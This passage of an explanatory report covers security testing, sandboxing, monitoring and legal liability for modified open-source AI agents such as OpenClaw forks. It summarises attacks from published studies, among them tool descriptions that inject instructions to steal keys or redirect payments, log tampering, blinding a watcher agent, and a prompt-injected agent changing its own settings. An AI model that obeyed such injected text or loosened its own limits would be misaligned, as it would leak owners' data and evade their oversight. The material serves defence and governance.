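At the price of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays, 149 runs would cost about $18 and take 50 minutes. Doing this for 40 tests would cost around $700, so most owners will want to save it for tests of the worst outcomes, such as deleted files or leaked passwords.

An agent can still be unsafe after 149 clean runs. If it took the harmful action 1% of the time, there would be a 22% chance that all 149 runs came out clean, yet an agent that met the same situation 100 times a week would take the action about once a week. The runs also have to vary as real work does, because repeating one email 149 times shows little about how the agent handles other emails.

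Checking whether a change made an agent worse takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, an owner would need about 1,140 runs of each version. Few owners will do that, which is a good reason to put the most important limits in code that they can test without the model.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes fixed limits outside the model, such as a list of permitted web addresses, from detectors, which recognise an attack only some of the time. It advises against relying on detection alone.

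The brief also cites a rule of thumb called the "lethal trifecta". An agent is at particular risk of leaking private data if it can read that data, receives text from strangers and can send messages out. The agent that looked up the iPad receipt meets all three conditions. Letting it write only to approved contacts would make data theft much harder, but the owner would have to approve each new contact.

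A modification can give an agent the last of the trifecta's three abilities without looking dangerous. For example, an owner might add an email tool to an agent that previously could only read private notes and web pages. The old tests would probably all pass, because none of them involves sending email. Checking for the three abilities takes a minute and is worth doing whenever the owner adds a tool to the inventory.

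Removing or restricting an agent's abilities seems to work better than trying to spot their misuse, judging by tests by Niu and colleagues. They compared attack success rates on OpenClaw and SeClaw, the version with extra defences, for the attacks that each defence was meant to stop. The success rate of attacks through code in skills was 66 percentage points lower on SeClaw, mainly because it doesn't load plugins bundled with skills. For attacks through a skill's written instructions, the rate was 28 points lower, which Niu and colleagues attribute to SeClaw's tighter limits on what skills may do. For the attacks that SeClaw's filter for incoming text was meant to stop, it was only 6 points lower. The two products differ in several ways at once, so these figures don't measure the effects of single defences.

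### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues argue that the harness should treat the model as an operating system treats an untrusted user, enforcing its limits whatever the model outputs. They designed 16 attacks to test whether four agents written by other people do this.

Besides OpenClaw, the tests covered IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. IronClaw is a security-focused reimplementation in Rust that runs many of its tools in small sandboxes, which can reach only the workspace and a list of web addresses. Nanobot is a minimal agent with a core loop of under 6,000 lines. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a container with protected settings and a filtered network connection. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

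| Agent | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Much of the difference between the agents came from sandboxing. OpenClaw doesn't use a sandbox by default, and all five attacks on its protected files, settings and passwords worked. Nanobot blocked all five, and IronClaw and NemoClaw blocked four each. Nanobot's sandbox is also off by default, but the researchers turned it on because its documentation recommends this. Someone who installs Nanobot without turning on the sandbox would have less protection than the table shows.

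Two attacks worked on every agent. One exposed another user's conversations, and the other made the agent send messages to people it had no reason to contact. Putting the whole agent in a container doesn't stop either attack, because the conversations are inside the container and the agent needs its messaging account to work.

The failed attacks are weaker evidence than the successful ones, because an attack that works one time in five would fail three times in a row 51% of the time. The researchers ran the main tests with one Qwen model, then repeated the IronClaw tests with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5. Most attacks still worked, some only after rewording. The researchers did not measure how well the agents did ordinary work. Four attacks didn't apply to IronClaw, in some cases because it lacks the features they exploit, so it may be less useful for that work.

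NemoClaw did better here than in Niu and colleagues' tests, where it was barely more secure than OpenClaw. Much of the difference is probably due to the kind of attack. Many of Niu and colleagues' attacks lead the agent to reveal passwords it is allowed to read, and a container does little to prevent that. A container is much better at protecting files and settings that the agent should never touch.

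### Access limits for MCP servers

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) limits MCP servers much as a phone limits apps. Each server comes with a manifest that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user approves particular folders and web addresses, and the server runs in a container that blocks everything else.

A language model can draft these manifests from a server's code. The researchers sent drafts to the maintainers of 96 popular servers. Seventeen accepted the draft, four rejected it, four were still discussing it and 71 never answered. The paper's accuracy figure of 80.9% is therefore 17 of the 21 drafts that maintainers either accepted or rejected. In a separate check of 48 servers, 28 drafts exactly matched a manifest written by one of the researchers. Most mistakes in the other 20 were omissions, which would block something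 the server legitimately needs until somebody corrected the manifest.

The researchers then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped the attacks on eight, failed on five and gave partial protection on one that combined several attacks. It can stop a tool that turns malicious after the user has approved it. In one type of attack, a weather tool changes its description after the third use to include an instruction to fetch secret keys from a settings file, which the manifest doesn't allow the server to open. One failure involved a clock tool with a description that included an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different tool. The attack broke no rule because that other tool had permission to make transfers.

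The containers slowed the servers only slightly, adding about 90 to 430 milliseconds at startup and less than a millisecond to each later operation. The security results may be optimistic, however, because Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound themselves and wrote the manifests for ten of the servers by hand during testing. Those manifests may have set tighter limits than an ordinary user would.

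AgentBound also doesn't restrict tools built into the agent, such as OpenClaw's command line, and it can't contain code on somebody else's machine. It installs a server's package before it applies the network limits, so a malicious installation script could still contact its author.

### Watching the agent

Monitoring can catch harmful behaviour that nobody thought to test for, but only if the logs are reliable. In Pirch and colleagues' experiment, attackers could alter the logs of OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw. OpenClaw's security audit looked for a dangerous type of command but missed it when there was a line break before the bracket. Logs are safer on another machine, or in a file where the agent can add lines but not change existing ones. Read access also needs to be restricted, because logs can contain passwords. One of Niu and colleagues' attacks used an ordinary request to make the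 agent read its own log and reveal the passwords in it.

ClawKeeper adds a second agent, called the watcher, that inspects the main agent's actions and can make it pause and ask the user. The package also includes written safety rules and a plugin that checks and logs actions. An attacker could inject an instruction for the main agent to delete the rules or the plugin, but that instruction would not directly control the watcher, which is a separate copy of OpenClaw. The watcher still depends on plugins inside the main agent for its information. If an attacker removed them, the watcher would have nothing to inspect, so an owner should treat it as a warning if the main agent stops sending data.

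Liu and colleagues compared the whole package with seven other security tools for OpenClaw. They wrote 140 attacks, 20 of each type, and two people judged whether each tool had blocked each attack without harming legitimate functions. None of the other tools covered more than three of the seven attack types.

| Type of attack | ClawKeeper | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 90% | 65% |
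| Leaks of passwords and private data | 85% | 70% |
| Exceeding permissions | 85% | 60% |
| Dangerous commands | 90% | 45% |
| Changes to settings files | 90% | 65% |
| Insecure configuration | 85% | 65% |
| Malicious skills | 90% | 60% |

ClawKeeper stopped 123 of the 140 attacks, or 88%. With only 20 cases per type, the gap for leaks (17 against 14) could easily be chance, but the gap for dangerous commands (18 against 9) probably isn't. The more serious problem is that the people who built ClawKeeper also wrote the test, and may have written the kinds of attacks they had prepared for. They also left unprotected OpenClaw out of the comparison, so some of the 88% may be attacks that the model, GLM-5, would have refused anyway.

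All 140 cases were attacks, so the tests didn't measure how often ClawKeeper interrupts legitimate work. Running the watcher on the owner's computer takes about as much computing power as running a second OpenClaw, and running it in the cloud means sending a record of every session to another machine. Each pause also adds an approval prompt, and people tend to stop reading these prompts.

### Rolling back

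An owner who finds a problem can restore an earlier snapshot of the agent. This reverses bad edits to the code, instructions, settings and memory, including edits that nobody has identified. It can't recall a sent email or make a stolen password secret again.

The snapshot also has to be older than the problem. A false memory may be there for months before it does harm, and restoring a copy from last week would bring it back. SeClaw checks its memory and saves snapshots, but in Niu and colleagues' test, attacks on its memory succeeded only about one percentage point less often than on OpenClaw's. The test measured whether attacks worked, so it didn't capture the benefit of snapshots, which help only after somebody has noticed an attack.

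Restoring old files can weaken security because an old version of the program brings back its old flaws, and the recovery process may have flaws of its own. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), version 2026.4.23 of OpenClaw restored its settings file with permissions that let other users of the same computer read it. OpenClaw fixed this in the next version. After a rollback, an owner should install the missing security fixes and check file permissions before reconnecting the agent to the internet.

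### The Trail of Bits audit of OpenClaw

Containment also depends on the harness enforcing its rules correctly. The Trail of Bits audit examined whether OpenClaw does. Of the 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, 2 were high-severity, 16 medium and 6 low, according to ClawBeat.

One recurring fault was that permission limits got lost when a request took several steps. Suppose a colleague who may read the owner's calendar but not change it asks the agent to plan a meeting. If the agent hands part of the job to a sub-agent without passing on the colleague's limits, the sub-agent may act with the owner's full permissions and move other appointments. Testing a single request to change the calendar would not reveal this fault, because the agent would correctly refuse.

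Trail of Bits also found that OpenClaw sometimes checked one thing and then acted on another. The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) describes two earlier flaws of this kind in one of OpenClaw's sandboxes. The sandbox checked that a file was inside the permitted folder, but an attacker could redirect the path after the check but before the action, and so read or change files outside the folder. In a third flaw, OpenClaw trusted a label on each request indicating whether the sender was the owner, without comparing it with the sender's login. Version 2026.4.22 fixed all of them, so anyone who has pinned an older version may be relying on a sandbox with known flaws.

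The audit also showed that a long-running task should recheck its permissions as it runs. If the owner withdraws a colleague's access at noon, a job the colleague started that morning should lose access too. Anyone who adds sub-agents or scheduled jobs to a fork needs two tests, one that passes a restricted request through every step and one that withdraws access while a job is running.

The audit was part of a programme in which Trail of Bits and OpenAI use AI models to search open-source software for flaws. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, engineers review the findings before they reach a project's maintainers, so the 24 flaws are probably real. They are unlikely to be the only ones, since Fort reports in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*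 that his company found 15 others within a few weeks in early 2026.

The auditor was not entirely independent. OpenAI employs OpenClaw's creator and supports its foundation, and Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal* cites a report that OpenAI was in talks to buy Trail of Bits. Nothing suggests that anyone held back findings, but a second audit by a company without these ties would be stronger evidence.

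Version 2026.8.1, which includes the fixes, is the release OpenClaw calls 2.0 (SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates*, 2026). It also lets several people share one agent session, but it is unclear whether the auditors examined this feature. OpenClaw's developers warn that the sharing controls are not a security boundary (Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*), so people who don't trust each other should have separate agents.

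### How an owner's changes undo the defences

OpenClaw 2.0 came with a new sandbox for untrusted code, but it is off by default, and the new store for passwords and keys doesn't encrypt them (ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report in The Register). TechSpot also reports that sandboxing remains off. Upgrading to 2.0 therefore doesn't sandbox an agent unless the owner turns the feature on. Neither source gives the maintainers' reason, but the most likely one is convenience, since easier installation was a main aim of the release and a sandbox can stop an agent from doing things a new user expects.

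A single setting can disable other defences. An advisory on GitLab describes an OpenClaw flaw that appeared when an owner let anyone on Slack send the agent direct messages. The agent then also accepted privileged commands from all of them, which the owner had not intended. In versions before 2026.2.21, OpenClaw's own developers made a similar mistake by starting the agent's browser with an option that turned off its internal sandbox (GCVE (2026)). Anyone who copied that line into a fork would have kept the problem after upstream removed it.

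Owners often loosen a limit for one task and then forget to restore it. They may give a container access to their whole home folder because the agent needs one file in it, or allow all web addresses because one download failed. OpenClaw refuses to install an add-on if its scan finds dangerous code or can't finish, but the release notes in *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1* mention an override that installs it anyway. An inventory that includes permissions and overrides makes these exceptions easier to find and remove.

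An agent can loosen its own limits if it can edit them. Snyk lists a flaw in older versions of OpenClaw that let a prompt-injected model change settings reserved for the operator. The owner of a fork can create the same danger without any bug by letting the agent edit the settings file. The sandbox configuration should therefore be stored where the agent can't write to it, even if the owner then has to make every change by hand.

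In OpenClaw 2.0, an owner's one-time approval of an automation expires if the automation's behaviour later changes, TechSpot reports. Owners can likewise retest their own limits on an agent after every modification. They can start a command line inside the agent's sandbox, try to write a file outside the workspace and try to contact an address that isn't on the allowlist. Both attempts should fail, whichever model the agent uses.

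## Who is responsible for a modified agent

Suppose that in January 2027 a photo-storage company in the EU forks a free, open-source agent to manage its customers' albums. The agent runs on a large AI company's model. The company adds an MCP server, written by an independent developer, that finds duplicate photos. An employee gets tired of confirming deletions and changes the approval rule so that the agent stops asking. The tool then wrongly labels thousands of photos as duplicates, and the agent deletes them. A family loses its only pictures of a grandmother, a wedding photographer loses a client's album, and the photo-storage company pays €40,000 in refunds.

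The model developer, the upstream maintainers, the tool's author, the company and its employee all contributed to this. In the EU, the company will probably be held responsible for most of it, but the three losses fall under different rules.

### The family's claim under the new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, entitles people to compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It counts software as a product and covers products first supplied or used commercially from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", and a correction in May 2026 added the day itself. Member states have until the same date to put the Directive into national law, so no court has yet applied it.

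Of the three losses, only the family's is covered. The Directive entitles individuals to compensation for injury, damage to property and the destruction of data, but not data used for professional purposes. This excludes the photographer's album. The company's refunds are also excluded because they are a purely financial loss. The photographer and the company would have to rely on contracts or other national law. The family may not get much. According to the recitals (explanatory notes) in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), people can claim the cost of restoring lost data, but there may be no material loss if they have a backup. Whether the family can claim for the pictures' sentimental value depends on national law.

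The company is the obvious defendant. Anyone who develops a product for their own use counts as a manufacturer, and the company put the agent into service by using it in its business. It could argue that it sells photo storage, which is a service, and that the Directive doesn't cover services as such. This argument looks weak because the recitals treat software as a product even when customers use it only through the cloud, but a court would have to decide.

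The upstream maintainers are probably not liable, because the Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A business that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects. The exemption ends when the supplier charges for the software, or takes personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that sells a packaged edition of OpenClaw therefore can't rely on the exemption.

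The same test applies to the developer of the duplicate finder. If the developer gave the tool away as a hobby, the family can claim only from the company. If the developer sold it, the family can claim the full amount from either of them, and whichever one pays can try to recover a share from the other. If the developer is a small software firm, its contract with the company can waive the company's right to recover that share.

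The model's developer could be liable in the same way if the model was defective. But the harness allowed what the model did, and the maker of a component has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the product around it. The employee is not a manufacturer, importer or seller, so the family has no claim against them under the Directive. National employment law determines whether the company can recover anything from the employee.

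Contract terms don't change the family's rights. OpenClaw's MIT licence, like most open-source licences, offers the software "as is" and disclaims all liability, but the Directive bars any contract term that reduces liability to the injured person. The company's own terms of service can't limit its liability for this claim either.

### Forking a commercial product

The answer is less certain if upstream is a business that sells the agent. The fork then modifies a product already on the market. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard,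 changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

Removing the approval step clearly increases the risk of lost photos. People could disagree about whether it also changes the agent's "performance, purpose or type", but adding a tool that selects photos for deletion strengthens the argument that it does.

A company that modifies a commercial product escapes liability if it can prove that the defect was in a part its modification did not affect. It would probably lack this defence if it had forked a free product. Suppose the photos disappeared because of an old flaw in upstream's file-handling code. The company could use the defence if upstream were commercial. But a non-commercial original was never placed on the market, so the company's version seems to count as a new product instead of a modified one, and the company would be responsible for all of it. This follows from the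 definitions, but no court has confirmed it.

A manufacturer is treated as controlling modifications that it "authorises or consents to", and an open-source licence authorises every modification in advance. Read literally, this could make a commercial upstream developer liable for forks it doesn't know about. One of the recitals suggests otherwise, since it says that a manufacturer doesn't consent to an added component merely by making the addition technically possible or by not prohibiting it. But that recital doesn't deal with open-source licences, and if the fork's owner were bankrupt and the upstream developer rich, a claimant would have good reason to test the literal reading in court.

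### Missing updates and agents that learn

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after the product's release. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a lack of updates needed for safety that it could have supplied. If the photos had disappeared because the company failed to merge a three-month-old security fix, it could hardly argue that its fork was safe when the company started using it. But a better version upstream doesn't by itself make the fork defective, so the family would still have to show that the fork lacked the safety people are entitled to expect.

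The rules also cover changes that nobody made by hand. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. If an agent's continuous learning amounts to a substantial modification, the law treats the changed product as newly supplied from the time of the change, and the ten-year limit on claims starts again. It is unclear how a court would apply this to an agent that edits its own memory every day, since each edit on its own may not be substantial.

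The family doesn't have to explain how the agent works. If the family shows its claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court will presume the product was defective. A component inventory and reliable logs could therefore help the company prove which part failed, or help the family prove that the company had removed the approval rule.

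### When the AI Act makes a modifier the provider

The EU's AI Act regulates how organisations build and use AI but doesn't itself compensate victims. Most of its duties fall on the provider, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as whoever develops an AI system and supplies it, or puts it into service, under their own name. The photo company probably counts as the provider of its modified agent, since putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The duties are light for an ordinary agent. The main one, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI.

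The company is also a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) says that, under the Commission's November guidelines on transparency, this status depends on responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how people use it. Technical control isn't necessary, so a company that rents a hosted agent can still be its deployer.

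The heavy duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring, education or law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways somebody else can become the provider of such a system. They can put their own name on it, substantially modify it in a way that leaves it high-risk, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

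None of these covers the deleted photos, because managing albums is not a high-risk use. The company could have removed every safeguard in the agent without triggering Article 25. But if it used the same agent to rank job applications, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it left the code unchanged.

A substantial modification is a change that the original provider's conformity assessment (the formal check against the high-risk requirements) did not foresee. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. Suppose the company had bought an assessed recruitment agent and removed the step in which a recruiter confirms each rejection. This would very likely be substantial, because human oversight is one of the high-risk requirements. The European Commission's *Recital 128* also gives a new software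 architecture as an example of a change that may require a new assessment, which suggests that rewriting the control loop could count as substantial.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, lists changes that can alter a system's risk, including new tools, agent scaffolding, revised system prompts, weaker filters and different arrangements for human oversight. None of these is automatically a substantial modification. Even an adjustment in the vendor's own settings screen, such as a lower cut-off for shortlisting candidates, could shift the risk. A change that the provider planned for in the first assessment doesn't count as substantial, so providers have a reason to describe their systems broadly at the start.

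This test needs an assessed original to compare against, which a general-purpose agent usually lacks. The agent's purpose can also drift. Schnurr describes HR staff who use a general assistant to summarise CVs and then start comparing candidates with it, and an agent that enters a high-risk area by itself while pursuing a broader goal. Article 25 was not written for either case, and it is unclear who would become the provider. According to datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider can't exclude high-risk uses in its terms of service if it promotes them elsewhere.

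When a modifier becomes the provider, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, describe known failure modes and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of tools and components must also agree in writing what help they will give, but those who publish their tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt. A company that assembles a recruitment agent from free and open-source components may therefore have all of a provider's duties without being entitled to help from anyone.

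### Why changing the harness does not make a new model

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude or GPT. Under the European Commission's guidelines on these rules (2025), someone who modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification has to use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

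Under the guidelines, training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. If the model's size stays the same, the test therefore depends on the amount of data. Someone who modified a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need to train it on more than 5 trillion further tokens to meet it. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for the most powerful models is a third of 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

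The photo company used no training compute. Its tool and approval rule left the model unchanged, so the model's developer is still its provider, and the company is responsible for the system built around the model.

This is a sensible division of work, but the compute test misses changes to the harness. Lee and colleagues' tests of science agents showed that a harness alone can make a model far more likely to give harmful answers. The rules on high-risk systems might cover such a change, but only if the agent has a high-risk use.

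### Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices supplied commercially in the EU. Manufacturers have to assess risks, fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years, and report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about it.

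Anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others takes on a manufacturer's duties for the part they changed, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security. The definition of a substantial modification closely resembles the AI Act's. Schnurr describes draft Commission guidance for judging software updates by whether they introduce new routes of attack or change the likelihood or impact of known risks. By that standard, an ordinary security fix should easily count as routine, but it is hard to say the same of adding an outside tool or removing an approval step.

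If the photo company only runs its fork on its own servers, it isn't supplying a product and probably has no duties as the fork's manufacturer. It would have those duties if it sold the fork to other photo services, and perhaps if it built the agent into an app that customers install.

The Act also places lighter duties on open-source stewards, organisations that give sustained support to free software meant for commercial use. The OpenClaw Foundation could be one. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they can't be fined. Volunteers who contribute code to somebody else's project have none of these duties. Manufacturers that find a flaw in an open-source component will have to report it to the component's maintainers and share any fix they have written, which could bring some fixes from forks back upstream.

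Many of these duties do not apply yet. The AI Act dates below come from the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* and include the delays that took effect in July 2026. The Cyber Resilience Act dates are those set when it was adopted in 2024.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act transparency duties, and the Commission's power to fine model providers |
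| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 9 December 2026 | New Product Liability Directive, for products released from that day |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other Cyber Resilience Act duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

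According to Modulos, which sells compliance software, high-risk systems on the market before the delayed dates are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. A fork could therefore lose its exemption because of a modification that its owner considered maintenance.

### The same loss in the United States

The United States has no general federal statute on who pays when an AI agent causes a loss, so liability depends mostly on contracts and state law. The family would probably sue the company for negligence, and would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Letting an agent delete customers' only copies without confirmation or a backup looks careless. An employer is generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work, so the family would have little reason to pursue the employee.

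The kind of loss could be a bigger obstacle to a claim than proving carelessness. Many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and courts have disagreed about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. The company's terms of service may also cap what it owes or require arbitration. US courts enforce such terms in many cases where the EU's Directive would override them.

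Strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, is also a matter of state law, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. If an agent does count, courts would still have to decide whether the relevant product is the upstream developer's agent or the company's fork.

The MIT licence is more useful to the upstream maintainers here. US courts generally enforce clear disclaimers between businesses, though many states make exceptions for serious misconduct. The photo company accepted the licence when it copied the code, so it would struggle to recover the money it refunded from the maintainers. The family never agreed to the licence, so the disclaimer doesn't automatically bind them. But they would have to persuade a court that volunteers owe a duty of care to the customers of a company that changed their code, which would be difficult when the company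 wrote the harmful rule. Courts have not settled how far any such duty extends when the flaw was in the original code.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that somebody else was at fault or that they could not have foreseen the harm. The law doesn't determine how to divide liability among them.

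### Industry's division of roles

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large AI developers, calls agent security a shared responsibility. In its brief, model developers assess general risks and work on defences against prompt injection. Deployers run the agent in a sandbox, limit its access, watch for unusual behaviour and keep logs where appropriate. Users decide how much to trust an agent and what permissions to give it. Outside parties such as merchants may be able to check what an agent is authorised to do.

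The brief also lists tool and harness providers, but it only describes what they supply and gives them no tasks. This is odd, because most failures in modified agents come from the harness and its add-ons. The photo company both changed the harness and deployed it, so it would at least have the deployer's tasks, but a developer who publishes a fork for others to run would have none. The brief is not law, and the members of the group that published it have an interest in placing much of the work on the businesses that use their models.

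### The dispute over duties for modifiers

The case for placing strict duties on modifiers is that they are often the only ones who can repair the agent, since the upstream developers may not know the fork exists. Schnurr argues that responsibility should fall on those best placed to manage the risk. In the photo case, that is the company that removed the approval rule.

Strict duties could also make agents less safe. If every merge might require a new assessment, a small company would merge less often and run software with known flaws for longer. Some companies would give up on open-source agents and buy a closed product whose security they can't inspect. Schnurr warns against a definition so broad that it deters providers and deployers from improving their systems, and would exclude routine updates. The authorities could require a periodic check of whether many small changes add up to a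 substantial one. This would suit agents well, because an owner can add ten harmless-looking tools in a year and end up with a very different system. The paper's publisher, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, received support or input for the series from companies that would benefit from a narrow definition, including Apple and Microsoft, though the views are Schnurr's own.

Exemptions for open-source developers have the opposite weakness, because none of these EU rules would force an unpaid volunteer to fix an abandoned project such as tokio-tar. Making volunteers liable probably wouldn't produce many fixes either, because they could stop publishing. EU law instead places the cost on businesses that use the free code. This gives them a reason to maintain it or pay somebody who will, at least where consumers could sue them.

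That solution fails when no business is involved. Suppose a hobbyist's modified agent deletes files from a neighbour's shared drive. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, and the Product Liability Directive excludes software developed and supplied non-commercially. The neighbour would have to rely on ordinary national law and prove the hobbyist was at fault. The Directive also doesn't cover business victims such as the wedding photographer, even when a company caused the loss. For them, the most useful protection is a contract, signed beforehand, that states who must install security fixes, how quickly, and who pays if the agent deletes something it shouldn't.
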